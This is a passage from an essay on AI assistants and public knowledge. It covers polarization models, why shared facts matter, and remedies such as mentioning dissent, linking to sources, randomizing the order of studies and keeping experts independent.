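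Zollman's review describes three quite different models in which groups polarize once members trust each other but distrust outsiders. In one of them, people average their opinions only with opinions close to their own. Suppose four people think a claim is 20%, 30%, 70% and 80% likely to be true, and each ignores anyone more than 20 points away. The first two settle at 25% and the last two at 75%, and the two pairs never move closer.

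Two hostile camps don't provide the kind of variety that helps researchers. In Zollman's simulations, a scientist's good results can persuade two neighbours to try the better treatment. Their results may then persuade the next neighbours, so the treatment can spread through the whole group. If the group is split into camps that distrust each other, the treatment may never spread from one camp to the other. People within each camp also hold similar beliefs, so a country with two slanted assistants would have two publics, each with a narrow range of views. Mill thought that errors harden into prejudices when people attend to only one side, which can happen in either camp as easily as under a single dominant assistant.

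Shared facts also make disagreement more useful. Voters who accept the same death rates for coal and nuclear power can argue about waste and the risk of a rare disaster. If each side has its own death rates, they can't get to those questions, and after a new policy takes effect they won't agree on whether it worked. But if everyone depends on one assistant, its mistakes and its developer's slant reach everyone. It is safer to have several assistants that agree on settled facts because their developers checked the evidence separately. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a similar case for variety among models.

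### Remedies and their costs

An assistant can mention dissent and say how much expert support it has. On warming, it might say that a handful of scientists attribute warming to natural cycles and that nearly all others reject this, partly because the upper atmosphere has cooled. This addresses much of Mill's concern, but it makes answers longer and gives weak theories a larger audience. Some readers will remember that there was a dispute and forget how lopsided it was. On many questions, nobody has measured how much support the dissent has, so the assistant would have to estimate it. For settled questions, assistants should probably leave dissent out of short answers unless the user asks or has evidently heard the rival claim.

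Links to sources let users find things the assistant's summary left out. Checking them takes time and skill, so they help most the readers who already have both. Links can also reassure readers falsely, since three linked articles may all repeat one model's answer. Linking to the original study or dataset avoids this, though most people find a study harder to read than a news story. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting the amount of model-written text in the collections assistants search, but this wouldn't exclude an article whose author took only the ideas from a chatbot.

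Developers could also vary answers where the evidence is open. On the minimum wage, an assistant might give every user both a study that found job losses and one that found none, but change which came first so that each led for half of them. It would have to choose the order at random, because matching it to a user's politics would be flattery. The order of the studies would then be less likely to tilt public opinion as a whole one way. But neighbours who compared their answers might think the assistant inconsistent or biased, and outside testers would find the assistant harder to check. A developer that wrongly treated a settled question as open would also mislead some users for no benefit.

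None of this keeps experts independent. To stay independent, researchers could write down their own judgment before consulting an assistant, and surveys of experts could ask whether they had used one. In experiments on information cascades, people who announced what their own evidence suggested, instead of following the crowd, gave those after them better information. But experts would have to work without an assistant at the stage when it would save them the most effort, and survey organisers couldn't verify their answers. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better ways of pooling what people have learned for themselves always improve welfare. In practice that means paying for regular surveys, public data and sites where people explain their reasoning, even though most users will see the results only through an assistant.
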